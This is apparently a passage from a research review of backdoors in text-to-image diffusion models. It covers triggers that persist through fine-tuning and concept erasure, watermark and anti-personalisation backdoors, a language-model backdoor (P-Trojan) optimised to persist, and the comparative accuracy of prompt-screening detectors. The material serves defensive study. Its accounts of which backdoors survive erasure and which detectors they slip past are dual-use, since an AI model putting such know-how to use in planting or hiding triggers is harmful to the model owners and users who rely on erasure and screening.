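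In the ordinary text encoder, a fixed penalty meant to protect clean prompts barely changed the backdoors' success rates, which were 96.5% to 98.7% with the penalty and 97.2% to 99.1% with no protection. The penalty also didn't keep the encoder's outputs on clean prompts any closer to the original, so it may have been too weak to test whether the backdoors rely on weights that clean prompts hardly use. When Lu and colleagues increased the penalty, the success rate of the lookalike-character trigger collapsed, which suggests that this trigger relies on some of the same weights as clean prompts.

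The result was very different in two models that already carried LoRA adapters, one for anime and one for photorealistic images. In these models, the fixed penalty reduced the success rate to zero, while training without it reached 100%. The threshold for success was also stricter, at a cosine similarity to the target of 0.995, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary encoder. This may explain part of the difference between the two settings, but it can't explain the difference within the adapted models, where the same threshold applied with and without the penalty.

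Lu and colleagues also present a version with a varying penalty that reached 100% in the adapted models, so a backdoor was still possible there despite the overlap. They did not fine-tune the backdoored models afterwards, so their results concern how backdoors form. Given these results, it is risky to assume that a trigger and clean prompts use separate weights.

### Distortion without the trigger

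When an attacker trains the encoder to respond to a trigger, the same updates can also change its response to clean prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found this in Stable Diffusion v1.4 after poisoning the text encoder with Struppek and colleagues' method. In their example, the trigger is the character "6" and the target is a black-and-white style. The poisoned model produces a colour picture for the clean prompt "a black and white photo of a cat".

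They measured how far the encoder's output had moved with a semantic drift score,

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\!\left(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\right)$$

where $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the vectors that the clean and the backdoored encoder produce for prompt $x$. The test prompts combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of the target style, such as "grayscale photo", and the control prompts used neutral words such as "image". None of them contained the trigger. For the black-and-white backdoor, the average drift was 9.43 times as large on the style prompts as on the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for a blur style and 1.50 for a backdoor that inserted a dog.

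The images changed accordingly. For the black-and-white backdoor, the CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, but barely changed on the controls. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). For the dog backdoor, there was no significant difference (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures don't support their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts. At the 5% quantile, the loss of similarity was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. At the 1% quantile, the loss was slightly larger for the unrelated prompts.

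Their explanation starts from a linear approximation. Let $\Delta f(x)=f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the drift for a prompt. Near the target $x_0$,

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J_{\Delta}(x_0)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small change of meaning and the matrix $J_{\Delta}$ describes how quickly the drift varies around the target. The attack pulls triggered prompts towards the target while the clean term in its loss holds the target itself roughly in place, so much of the distortion ends up in the region around it. In line with this, small changes of wording altered the drift more for style prompts than for the controls, and the changes lay mostly along a few directions.

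Standard quality tests can easily miss the damage because few captions in a general collection ask for a black-and-white photograph. A textual-inversion backdoor, which adds only one new word vector, seems to cause much less damage. When Chen and Zhu tested one, the scores for style prompts and controls largely overlapped.

Chen and Zhu call the distortion "persistent", meaning that it is present without the trigger. They did not test whether it survives fine-tuning, but if a user leaves the encoder frozen, the distortion in its vectors will last as long as the backdoor. Chen and Zhu also argue that a repair aimed only at the trigger would leave most of the distortion in place, because such a repair changes how the encoder treats the trigger and has little effect on prompts without it. A user who trains the encoder on black-and-white photographs would be training the region that the attack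 distorted. That might weaken the backdoor faster than training on other subjects, but no one has tested this.

### SleeperMark, a watermark built to survive

Wang and colleagues designed SleeperMark to help a model's owner prove that somebody else's product comes from that model, even if the owner can only send prompts to the product and can't inspect its weights. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the model hides a 48-bit message in the image, which otherwise looks almost the same as usual. The owner recovers the message with a separate decoder.

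The first stage produces that decoder and a fixed, barely visible pattern that encodes the message. One objective makes the message readable, and two others keep the marked image close to the original. The second stage trains the denoiser with three more objectives. The first trains it to add the pattern to images from triggered prompts during the last part of denoising. The second keeps the earlier part of denoising the same as in the original model, so that the trigger doesn't change the content of the image. The third keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on ordinary prompts.

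This design is meant to make the trigger do the same thing whatever the rest of the prompt means. Fine-tuning for a new style or subject changes how the model draws particular things, and the designers hoped this would weaken the trigger's response less if the response wasn't tied to any of them.

The researchers counted a message as present only if the chance of a false match was below one in a million, which by their formula means at least 41 of the 48 bits must match. The table gives the share of images that passed, with WatermarkDM's results from the same tests.

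| Later training of Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Steps | SleeperMark | WatermarkDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% | 88.3% |
| LoRA on *Naruto* pictures, rank 20 | 2,000 | 99.2% | 0% |
| LoRA on *Naruto* pictures, rank 640 | 2,000 | 98.0% | 0% |
| DreamBooth, average of five subjects | 1,000 | 93.4% | 21.0% |
| ControlNet, trained to follow outlines | 20,000 | 95.5% | 0% |

The sample images suggest that the model learned the new style, subject and control in these runs, so weak training alone does not explain why the watermark survived. DreamBooth, which updated every weight in the denoiser, eroded it fastest. The rate fell from 96.9% at 800 steps to 93.4% at 1,000, and the test ended there, so it is unknown how long the watermark would last under full fine-tuning. The ControlNet result is less informative than its 20,000 steps suggest, because ControlNet in its standard form freezes the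 original denoiser and trains an additional network beside it.

The comparison with WatermarkDM is problematic, partly because the two watermarks have different pass criteria. SleeperMark can lose seven bits and still pass, whereas WatermarkDM's picture must stay structurally close to a fixed original. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), who introduced WatermarkDM in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, found that its picture still appeared after DreamBooth training, though in altered form. A person might recognise such a picture even if it failed the automatic check. The 21.0% in the DreamBooth test is also an average over five models, and the figure would be similar if one had kept the watermark and four had lost it.

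Even so, the difference between 98% and zero after the same LoRA training is too large to dismiss as an effect of scoring. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025), which proposes another watermark for diffusion models, also describes existing schemes as vulnerable to fine-tuning.

The supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) examines the weights for the cause. The researchers fine-tuned the whole watermarked model on MS-COCO, then compared each weight's change with the change the watermark had made to it. Fine-tuning had countered the watermark mainly in layers that carried little of it. This supports the idea that where the watermark is stored matters, but the measure is partly biased towards that result. Because it divides the later change by the watermark's change, a layer the watermark barely altered can get a large score from ordinary training.

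SleeperMark reduces image quality only slightly. On 30,000 MS-COCO captions, it raised FID from 16.24 to 16.72 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.57 to 31.05, while WatermarkDM raised FID to 19.07. On DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels instead of latents, SleeperMark raised FID from 12.91 to 13.03.

A user who wants to remove the watermark can weaken it faster by dropping the part of DreamBooth's loss that preserves the model's general knowledge. But removing the watermark this way would leave them with a nearly useless model. The supplement reports that after 600 steps, the model only repeated its few training pictures.

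### PersGuard, a backdoor against misuse of photos

*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a backdoor to stop people from personalising a model on somebody's photos without permission. The company that releases the model plants the backdoor in advance. If a user later trains the model on the protected photos, it should draw something else, such as Superman, instead of the person. Other versions stamp a warning sign on the image or leave the subject out. Training on anyone else's photos should remove the backdoor and work normally.

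PersGuard has to survive harder training than an ordinary backdoor does, because DreamBooth pairs the new subject's photos with a rare word, often "sks", that is part of PersGuard's trigger. The first premise of the basic explanation, that later training data doesn't contain the trigger, therefore doesn't hold.

The backdoor's training loss has three parts. The behaviour loss trains the model to associate the rare word with the protective image. The prior preservation loss keeps ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", working as before. The retention loss trains the model in advance on the protected photos, using the objective that the user is expected to apply later. When the user trains on those photos, the loss is already low, so its gradients are small and the weights that hold the backdoor change little. Photos of another subject produce a larger loss and change the weights more,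 which should overwrite the backdoor.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 50 steps of later training on both the text encoder and the denoiser. Liu and colleagues compared the generated images with the protected subject using DINO, an image-recognition network that gives higher similarity scores to images that look more alike. The score was 0.84 for a clean model and 0.30 for the PersGuard version that substitutes another object. In a separate test, the score was 0.94 to 0.95 without the retention loss and 0.77 with it. The retention loss clearly helped, but protection in that example was much weaker than in the main tests.

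A test with five faces also gave mixed results. Similarity to the real person fell from 0.75–0.91 to 0.51–0.55, while similarity to the Superman images rose to at least 0.95. PersGuard also worked on the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5, where similarity to the protected subject fell from 0.74 to 0.29, so triggers can also be trained to survive in models that don't use a U-Net.

Protection depended heavily on the protector correctly guessing what the user would do. In one comparison, the similarity score was 0.24 when the user chose the expected words, 0.78 when the user chose a different rare word, class name and caption, and 0.88 when the user had photos the protector had not seen. A version trained on more varied wording scored 0.53 and 0.56 in the last two cases. Textual inversion also got around much of the protection, with a score of 0.66 compared with 0.79 for a clean model.

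On general prompts, PersGuard raised FID from 12.37 to between 13.19 and 13.37. The warning-sign version also reduced the similarity between generated images and their subject from 0.74 to 0.54 when legitimate users personalised the model on unprotected subjects of the same class. With the object-swapping version, similarity was 0.78.

### Why ordinary backdoors may not last as long

SleeperMark and PersGuard show that a triggered behaviour can survive fine-tuning that teaches the model something new, with only a small loss of general image quality. A user therefore can't rule out a backdoor just because fine-tuning succeeded. But both survive because of training objectives that ordinary backdoors lack, and comparisons in the same papers show how much these objectives matter. For example, LoRA training that removed WatermarkDM hardly affected SleeperMark.

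Liu and colleagues also ran PersGuard's test on BadT2I, EvilEdit and a personalisation backdoor. The images' similarity to the protected subject was between 0.66 and 0.81, much closer to the clean model's 0.84 than to PersGuard's 0.30. They conclude that fine-tuning had effectively erased these backdoors. That may be an overstatement, because the images still resembled the backdoor target more than the clean model's did (0.44 to 0.62, against 0.21). The training data also contained the trigger word, so the test can't show how fast these backdoors would fade in ordinary use.

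What the protective triggers have to do is also easier or narrower than what most attacks require. SleeperMark adds a faint pattern without changing the content of the image, whereas an attacker who wants a cat in place of a dog depends on how the model draws cats and dogs, which later training may change. PersGuard only needs to survive 50 steps of a predictable kind of training, a twentieth as many as in the DreamBooth run in the SleeperMark tests, while an attacker seldom knows what a future user will train on.

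Research on language models has produced an even higher figure: P-Trojan, a backdoor optimised to survive later fine-tuning, has a reported persistence of over 99%. This strengthens the case that lasting backdoors are possible in neural networks generally, but the figure may not transfer to image generators. A language model processes the trigger and generates the response with one network, while an image generator passes the trigger from a text encoder to a separately trained denoiser, and users may train either or both. Success is also measured differently, since a few correct words are often enough for a language model to pass a test, whereas an image can lose detail or style gradually. Because P-Trojan was trained to survive, its result is a poor guide to how long ordinary backdoors last, even in language models.

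## Whether erasing a concept also erases a trigger that leads to it

Ordinary fine-tuning is unrelated to a backdoor's target, but concept erasure may try to remove that same target from the model. A company can use it to stop an image generator from drawing a certain celebrity, copying a living painter or producing explicit pictures, by changing the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch. In tests on Stable Diffusion, if an attacker had already planted a trigger for the erased concept, the trigger often kept working, even though the erasure should have left the model unable to produce that concept.

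### How concept erasure works

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) divides erasure methods into those that fine-tune the model and those that edit its attention matrices by a formula. ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is an early and much-used example of fine-tuning. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, to minimise

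$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_e)-y\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad y=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\mu\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Here $c_e$ is the prompt vectors of the concept's name, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\mu$ is the strength of the erasure. The bracket is the change the name makes to the noise prediction. An ordinary model amplifies this change to draw the celebrity. ESD trains the model to move in the opposite direction, so the name steers the image away from the celebrity's face.

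UCE (Unified Concept Editing) is a closed-form method, which means that it calculates the new weights directly. For each key or value matrix $W^*$ in cross-attention, it finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Wc_e-W^*c_a\rVert_2^2+\sum_r\lVert Wc_r-W^*c_r\rVert_2^2$$

The first term makes the name behave like a harmless anchor $c_a$, such as "a person". The second term preserves a list of other concepts $c_r$. An edit takes about 30 seconds, while ESD takes about an hour per 1,000 steps.

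Later methods build on these two. MACE trains a LoRA adapter to suppress the model's attention to the concept's words, then uses a formula to merge it into the weights. RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn also search for other inputs that still produce the concept and erase those. RECE alternates this search with UCE's edit, Receler adds small modules to the denoiser, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder.

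### The assumption about names

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues note in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) that these methods define a concept by text and steer the weights away from images associated with that text. This assumes that anyone who wants the concept will ask for it by name or in related words. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) criticises erasure based on a single keyword and erases a range of descriptions instead, which made the concept harder to recover in its tests. But a trigger can be a meaningless string that no natural description of the celebrity would contain.

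UCE's formula shows when such a trigger should survive. Setting the derivative of the expression above to zero gives the change in the output for a trigger vector $t$:

$$(W-W^*)\,t=k\,W^*(c_a-c_e),\qquad k=c_e^{T}M^{-1}t,\qquad M=c_ec_e^{T}+\sum_r c_rc_r^{T}$$

For the name, $t=c_e$ and $k$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 would turn the name fully into the anchor. For a trigger, $k$ depends on how much the trigger's vector overlaps with the name's.

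If the attacker altered the text encoder so that the trigger and the name produce the same vector, $k$ is the same for both, and UCE erases them together. If the attacker altered the cross-attention matrices instead, the trigger's vector is still very different from the name's, but the poisoned matrix $W^*$ turns it into the celebrity's keys and values. In that case $k$ can be close to zero, and the edit then barely affects the trigger. ESD is harder to analyse because it fine-tunes many weights at once, but its loss also contains the name and not the trigger.

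### What happened to planted triggers

In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger for a concept, then erased the concept to test whether the trigger still produced it. They first called this threat Toxic Erasure and renamed it the Erasure Evasion Backdoor in the latest version of the paper. In their main experiment, the concepts were ten celebrities, the model was Stable Diffusion v1.4, and a face classifier decided whether an image showed the right person.

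They compared four backdoors. The first used Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder, the second used EvilEdit's method of rewriting cross-attention, and the third came from poisoned training images. The fourth, their own, trained changes throughout the denoiser. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that showed the celebrity. The last row gives the accuracy for other celebrities in models that never had a backdoor, to measure the damage from erasure itself.

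| Backdoor | Before erasure | UCE | ESD | MACE | RECE | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 90.0 | under 10 | under 10 | under 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 44.1 |
| Cross-attention | 74.0 | 68.9 | 15.6 | under 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| Poisoned training images | 85.7 | 37.8 | 20.8 | 43.7 | 80.2 | 36.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole denoiser | 91.8 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 79.7 | 19.0 | 57.1 |
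| Other celebrities, no backdoor | 91.6 | 91.4 | 83.9 | 91.3 | 70.9 | 67.4 | 91.7 |

The UCE column fits the calculation above. The text-encoder backdoor nearly disappeared, while the cross-attention backdoor lost only about five points. An encoder backdoor is relatively likely to survive ordinary fine-tuning that changes only the denoiser, but here the encoder maps the trigger to the erased concept, which the denoiser no longer draws when prompted.

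AdvUnlearn is the exception. It left the text-encoder backdoor working 44.1% of the time because it changes the text encoder itself, where the trigger and the name are still different inputs. Grebe and colleagues suggest that backdoors survive better when the attack and the erasure change the same component. The UCE result supports this, but RECE also edits cross-attention and reduced the cross-attention backdoor to zero. RECE searches for any vector that still yields the celebrity's original keys and values, and this trigger's vector is one of them.

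The backdoor that was spread through the whole denoiser was the hardest to erase, and it still succeeded 57% of the time on average across the six erasure methods. After each method, the celebrity's own name produced the right face less than 9% of the time, so an owner who tested only the name would have thought the erasure had worked.

Receler resisted this backdoor best but did the most damage. Even without a backdoor, it reduced the accuracy for other celebrities from 91.6% to 67.4%. AdvUnlearn preserved the other celebrities almost perfectly and removed the backdoor planted through poisoned images, but left the whole-denoiser backdoor at 57.1%. No method did well against all four backdoors without a large loss elsewhere.

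The test conditions probably affected this ranking. Grebe and colleagues ran Receler for 100 steps instead of the recommended 1,000, because 100 were enough to erase the names and longer training degraded images of other celebrities. They also used a faster, approximate version of AdvUnlearn's search. Both methods might have removed more of the backdoor with their full settings. When Receler had just erased the name, after about 30 steps, the trigger still worked roughly half the time, and further training reduced that rate. The choice of training length for the whole-denoiser attack also took into account its results against these same six methods, so an attacker without that knowledge might do less well.

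The effect of erasure also varied between triggers. In one model with several backdoors, MACE cut one trigger's success rate from 87.6% to 0.4% but left another at 30.0%. Erasing five celebrities at once was very damaging even with no backdoor present, reducing the accuracy for other celebrities to 20.0% with RECE and 16.4% with Receler.

### Objects, explicit content and newer models

The results were similar for everyday objects such as birds and ships. The whole-denoiser backdoor still worked 94.2% of the time after UCE, 94.4% after RECE and 34.9% after Receler. The classifier had only ten classes, so a rate near 10% means the backdoor no longer worked. The text-encoder backdoor's success rate fell to about 10% under every method except AdvUnlearn, where it was still 82.8%.

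For explicit content, Grebe and colleagues used a detector to count exposed body parts in images generated from 931 sexual prompts. After erasure, the count averaged 72 for clean models and 503 for models with the whole-denoiser backdoor when the prompts included the trigger. The count rose from 52 to 819 with RECE but only from 18 to 38 with AdvUnlearn, so the method that resisted best depended on the concept. Some of the increase may have come from generally weaker erasure in the poisoned models rather than from the trigger.

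On Stable Diffusion v2.1, only three erasure methods, UCE, ESD and RECE, could be made to work. The whole-denoiser backdoor succeeded between 71.3% and 91.2% of the time after erasure, but it was less well hidden. After RECE, the celebrity's own name still produced their likeness 34.0% of the time in the poisoned model, compared with 0.4% in a clean one. An owner who saw this would have reason to suspect tampering.

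A smaller test on the transformer-based FLUX covered explicit content only. The backdoor raised the count from 275 to 761 after ESD and from 245 to 702 after UCE. This is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to U-Nets, although both methods were already less effective on a clean FLUX model than on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### What erasure leaves in the model

A trigger can bring back an erased face only if the model can still draw it. Research on erased models without backdoors suggests that this ability often remains. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 could still produce the erased concept from an empty prompt, given suitable starting noise. This worked in 71% to 98% of cases for nudity, across eight erasure methods, and in 68% to 78% of cases for one kind of fish, across five methods. The paper concluded that erasure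 had cut the link from words to images but left the visual knowledge in place.

The result was weaker for Van Gogh's style. Seven methods left 70% to 80% of the pictures recoverable, but STEREO, which is designed to withstand hostile prompts, left 44%. The recovered pictures often kept the composition but not the brushwork.

A more basic objection is that a good enough search might find starting noise for almost any picture, even one of something the model never learned to draw. In that case, reproducing a picture would be little evidence of what the model has learned. *TINA+* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, accepts that accurate reconstruction without text is not by itself a reliable test of what the model retains after erasure, and restricts the search to paths that resemble normal image generation.

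The stricter test gave similar results, reported in *VisualErase* (2026) by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, which also proposes a new erasure method. The test recovered Van Gogh's style in 76% of cases from the original model and in 46% to 74% from models treated with eight older methods. It never recovered the style from a model treated with VisualErase, so the test doesn't give every model a high score. But VisualErase trains the model directly on generating images without a prompt, which is what the test measures, and passing it doesn't prove that every trace of the style is gone.

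Rusanovsky and colleagues also examined nine erasure methods and found that models could still produce pictures of the erased concept from starting noise about as likely as the noise that produces ordinary pictures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that a prompt that seems safe in one test can bring the concept back with different random starting noise, even when nobody has searched for noise that does this.

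None of this research tested planted triggers, but it helps to explain why they survive. Erasure blocks only some of the routes to the celebrity's face, and the denoiser can still draw it. A trigger needs both this leftover visual knowledge and a route that the erasure missed. Most erasure methods disabled the text-encoder backdoor, although they probably left just as much visual knowledge in those models.

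### Does unlearning fail, or only unlearning by name?

Targeting the wrong words may explain why erasure fails against some backdoors, but it doesn't explain every failure. The cross-attention backdoor fell from 68.9% with UCE to zero with RECE, which looks beyond the concept's name by searching for other inputs. But RECE barely affected the whole-denoiser backdoor, and Receler and AdvUnlearn, which also search for other inputs, removed only part of it.

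This result doesn't extend to unlearning in general. Zhai and colleagues' patch disappeared quickly when they trained on captions that began with the trigger, and *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) applies unlearning to the trigger itself. Unlearning a trigger requires knowing it, and the model can still draw the backdoor target when someone asks for it by name. Erasing a concept doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the defender has to guess the right target, and any route to it that the method misses still works. Someone who wants to remove both the celebrity and the backdoor has to check both the name and the trigger.

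Methods that destroy the model's visual knowledge of a concept might remove both the concept and the trigger. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between methods that guide the model away from a concept and methods that make the concept itself unlikely. For each of 13 erased objects and styles, they used pictures to learn a new word vector. This brought the concept back in 71.2% of images after erasure with UCE, but in only 6.3% after STEREO and 0.6% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept.

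The stronger methods did much more damage to the rest of the model. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of images after UCE, compared with 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO. Grebe and colleagues did not test gradient ascent or STEREO against planted triggers.

VisualErase may erase a concept with less loss of image quality. It trains on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one with the concept edited out, and teaches the model to turn the first into the second both with and without the prompt. Erasing Van Gogh's style raised FID only from 14.0 to 14.7. A trigger that leads to the style would have to work through image-generation steps that this training has changed, which is some reason to expect the trigger to weaken. Xiang and colleagues tested the erased model against seven attacks, but all seven try to recover the concept from a model that had no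 backdoor before the erasure. It is unknown whether VisualErase also removes a trigger planted beforehand.

### Proposed remedies and the response from erasure researchers

Grebe and colleagues suggest looking for these backdoors but don't offer a method for removing them. Comparing the weights with those of a clean reference model exposed the cross-attention backdoor, which leaves an abrupt change, but the text-encoder and whole-denoiser backdoors were harder to spot. T2IShield, which monitors activity inside the model during generation, separated triggered from clean prompts fairly well. Its AUC was about 90%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about nine times out of ten.

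The developers of the erasure methods don't appear to have responded directly to the backdoor results. The closest thing to a response is a study by Lu and colleagues, including Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who helped develop ESD. They don't discuss backdoors, but they accept that ESD and UCE leave traces of the concept, and they recommend testing erasure in several ways because a method that passes one test may fail another.

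Grebe and colleagues propose adding planted backdoors to those tests. A developer would put a known trigger into a model, erase the concept and check whether the trigger still works. The paper's results show that testing one backdoor would not be enough, because RECE would pass with a backdoor in cross-attention and fail with one spread through the denoiser.

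## Screening prompts while the backdoor stays in the model

Input-level screening, unlike concept erasure, does not change the model's weights. A program checks each prompt, or how the model processes it, for signs of a trigger and blocks the request if it finds any. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues compare this to a firewall and recommend it to people who use someone else's model and have little computing power.

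Screening protects users only while the screening program runs. Suppose the furniture company screens every prompt on its website and then sends its checkpoint to a partner. The partner receives a working backdoor and no screen. If the partner trains the model further, even a perfect screen on the company's website would not affect how much of the backdoor survives in the new version. The screens in T2IShield and TNC-Detect do feed into a second stage that changes the weights to repair the model.

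### What the detectors measure

Cross-attention produces a map for each token in the prompt, showing which parts of the image that token influences. In an ordinary prompt, the maps for "dog" and "couch" differ. T2IShield relies on the finding that a trigger tends to impose its own pattern on the other tokens, making the maps alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe T2IShield's two variants. FTT reduces the structure of the maps to a single number and applies a cutoff, while CDA compares the maps through their covariances, which can reveal subtler changes. Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), from the same team as T2IShield, tracks how the maps change during generation, because triggers disturb the way attention to the end-of-prompt marker develops.

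UFID needs only the finished images. It makes several variants of a prompt, generates an image from each and measures how similar the images are. If a trigger forces the same picture every time, the images will be too similar.

T2IShield and UFID work best when the trigger takes over the whole image. Some triggers change only part of it, such as by adding a patch in one corner or replacing a dog with a cat, and the rest still follows the prompt. Zhai, who also led the work on BadT2I, and colleagues designed NaviT2I to catch these triggers too. It blanks out the prompt's words one at a time, skipping common ones such as "the", and measures how much the denoiser's internal activity changes at the first step. It then divides this by the change in the prompt's vectors. A word with a far higher ratio than the others suggests a trigger.

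NaviT2I can stop after one generation step because the prompt matters most early in the process. When the researchers switched prompts partway through generation, the image followed the first prompt even if it had guided fewer steps. Checking a prompt took 1.2 seconds on their hardware, compared with about 7.5 seconds for T2IShield and 33 for UFID.

SET, which Li and colleagues proposed in April 2026, multiplies the model's attention scores by factors between 0.2 and 20 and records how much the cross-attention output changes. It learns the normal range of these changes from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose response falls outside that range.

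Li, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) take a similar approach with NDDL, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. They train a small network on clean generations to predict how attention, the latent and the predicted noise will change from one step to the next. NDDL flags a prompt if these predictions are badly wrong over a short run of steps. It can also locate the trigger by swapping each word for a neutral one. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole sentence as the trigger. This helps with removing the backdoor afterwards, since many removal methods require the trigger.

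TNC-Detect, which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Backdoor Sentinel*, uses a simpler signal. For a prompt $c$, it compares the noise predictions $\hat\epsilon$ at neighbouring steps:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\left(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\right)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. With a clean prompt, the predictions change smoothly, but a trigger causes a jump at some steps. TNC-Detect flags the prompt if the value exceeds this threshold at any step in the first 60% of generation:

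$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from 500 clean prompts run through the same model. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6 and is higher at steps where clean prompts vary less, which limits false alarms late in generation.

An outside auditor can run TNC-Detect without seeing the weights, as long as the company operating the model shares its noise predictions. T2IShield, DAA, NaviT2I, SET and NDDL need access to the model's internals.

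Wang and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor could evade TNC-Detect by acting only in the last 40% of generation, which the method does not check. The backdoor never produced its target, probably because the image's content is already settled by then. When they trained a backdoor to suppress the jumps, detection became less accurate, but the model's images also got much worse.

### One test on five backdoors

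Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each backdoor, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Detector | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | Personalisation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 0.516 | 0.496 | 0.510 | 0.637 | 0.531 | 0.538 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.491 | 0.724 | 0.591 | 0.565 |
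| UFID | 0.509 | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.919 | 0.667 | 0.645 |
| NaviT2I | 0.914 | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.939 | 0.527 | 0.751 |
| TNC-Detect | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.744 | 0.962 | 0.749 | 0.861 |

VillanDiffusion was the easiest to detect because its trigger replaces the entire image. T2IShield did little better than guessing against most of the other backdoors. NaviT2I missed the personalisation backdoor, which disturbs the middle and later steps more than the first one.

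TNC-Detect came first in every column, but it is the researchers' own method. It scored only 0.744 on EvilEdit, though much of that apparent weakness may come from the backdoor, whose trigger produced its target only 46.8% of the time in the same paper. If that rate also held for the detection prompts, a detector that flagged exactly the prompts on which the backdoor worked would have flagged 234 of the 500 triggered prompts and scored 0.734.

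In the EvilEdit test, every triggered prompt asked for a "beautiful dog" but no clean prompt mentioned dogs, so some of the measured accuracy could reflect a response to dogs rather than to the trigger. Zhai and colleagues avoided this in their own EvilEdit test by using prompts about cats for both the clean and triggered sets.

Accuracy on an even mix of clean and triggered prompts is also a poor guide to how many false alarms a real service would have. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts contain a trigger and that a detector correctly classifies 86% of each kind. It would catch 86 triggers and block 13,986 clean prompts, so fewer than 1% of the blocked prompts would contain a trigger. NaviT2I's default threshold is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean score of clean prompts. If those scores follow the normal curve that its designers fit to them, it wrongly flags about 11.5% of clean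 prompts. Screening does not reduce image quality, but at that rate many ordinary users would get no image. A higher threshold would block fewer clean prompts but miss more triggers.

### The same detectors in other papers

Each of the four papers that propose a newer detector compares it with T2IShield and UFID. The table gives average accuracy. The averages for NDDL's paper are calculated from its results on five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

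| Paper | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | The paper's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 60.4% and 67.6% | 59.0% | 89.3% | NaviT2I |
| Wang and colleagues, *Backdoor Sentinel* | 53.8% and 56.5% | 64.5% | 75.1% | TNC-Detect, 86.1% |
| Li and colleagues, SET | 60.0% and 76.2% | 60.4% | 77.6% | SET, 84.8% |
| Li and colleagues, NDDL | 82.0% | 63.4% | 90.0% | NDDL, 98.1% |

In every paper, the researchers' own detector has the highest average. The averages vary partly because the papers test different sets of backdoors, but results also differ for individual backdoors. T2IShield's accuracy on BadT2I is about 51% in *Backdoor Sentinel*, 64% to 97% in the SET paper and 85% in the NDDL paper. NaviT2I detects a personalisation backdoor with 95.6% accuracy in its own paper and 52.7% in *Backdoor Sentinel*. Those two papers used different triggers, and Zhai and colleagues kept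 only the triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, which makes detection easier.

The papers also differ on when a trigger is most visible. NaviT2I uses the first step and SET the first five, whereas NDDL worked best on the middle of the process and worst on the beginning. With only the noise features, NDDL's accuracy on BadT2I fell to 58.7%, yet TNC-Detect reached 93.8% on the one-token version using noise predictions alone. Both results could be right, since the two methods process the noise differently, but they provide little support for the idea that all triggers share a single signal.

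SET's results depend heavily on its settings. With the chosen settings, its AUC averaged 95.1%, where 50% is chance. When Li and colleagues used 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the AUC fell to 44.5%. When they measured the response at a single denoising step instead of the first five, the AUC ranged from 14.3% to 68.3%. None of the 18 variations they tried scored above 77.6%. A defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't test which settings work, so 95.1% is closer to a best case than to what they should expect.

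### Triggers without a suspicious word

Many of these detectors work well when a single odd word triggers the backdoor, but IBA's trigger is a sentence structure. In tests by Li and colleagues, NaviT2I's AUC on IBA was 54.9%, and the two variants of DAA scored 72.1% and 78.3%. UFID scored 13.7%, and the CDA variant of T2IShield scored 5.5%.

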